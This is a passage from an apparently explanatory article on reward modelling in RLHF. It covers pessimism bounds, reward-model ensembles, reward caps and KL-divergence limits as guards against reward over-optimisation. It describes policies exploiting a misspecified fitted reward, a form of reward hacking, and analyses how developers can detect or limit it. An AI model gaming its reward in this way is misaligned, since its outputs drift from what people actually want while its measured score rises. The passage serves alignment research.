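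They also prove that, with n comparisons, the policy falls short of any chosen target policy by at most an amount of order 1/√n. This bound grows with the size of the reward class and with a coverage coefficient, which is large when some reward in the class fits the compared pairs well but is inaccurate on the target policy's outputs. Shrinking the class can only lower that coefficient, so a restriction helps here as long as the class still contains the true reward, which the theorem assumes.

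In the three-response example, suppose the data contain unlimited comparisons of A and B but none involving C. In an unrestricted class, the adversary can give C a very low score, so the pessimistic policy avoids C and, near β = 0, always gives A. If the class forces A and C to tie, the adversary cannot lower C's score without lowering A's, which the data fix relative to B's. Pessimism protects only against uncertainty within the class, and the data leave none, so the policy again splits between A and C and earns 0.693.

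### Ensembles and caps

An ensemble is a more practical way to be cautious. The developer trains several reward models, for example from different random starting points, and uses the lowest of their scores or subtracts a penalty for disagreement. Where comparisons are scarce, the models tend to disagree, which lowers the combined score. In experiments that extended Gao and colleagues' setup, conservative ensembles reduced over-optimisation, even with 25% label noise. Razin and colleagues suggest that several reward models are also less likely than one to leave the policy with no usable gradient.

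If all the members of an ensemble come from the same restricted class, they share its limitations. In the three-response example, every member would give A and C the same score. With enough comparisons of A and B, the members would also agree on the gap between their scores, and this agreement would look like confidence. An ensemble can reveal a misspecified class only if its members come from different classes, such as one that scores only length and another that also scores correctness.

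Capping the reward limits how much optimisation can raise a response's probability, even if the class does not contain the true reward. With fitted rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a response with a reference probability of one in a billion can reach at most about 0.002% under the optimised policy. The disaster described above needed a reward gap of 2.3, so it cannot happen under this cap. But the cap does not prevent errors smaller than itself. The rewards in Gans's example already lie between 0 and 1, and those in the fit to A and B can too, since the gap there is only 0.288. In both cases the policy still gets worse as β approaches zero.

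A direct limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy bounds how much the expected true reward can change, whatever the fitted reward. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the change is at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 can raise or lower the expected true reward by at most 0.1. To allow a larger divergence safely, the developer needs fresh human judgements of the trained policy's responses, because the fitted reward usually keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall.
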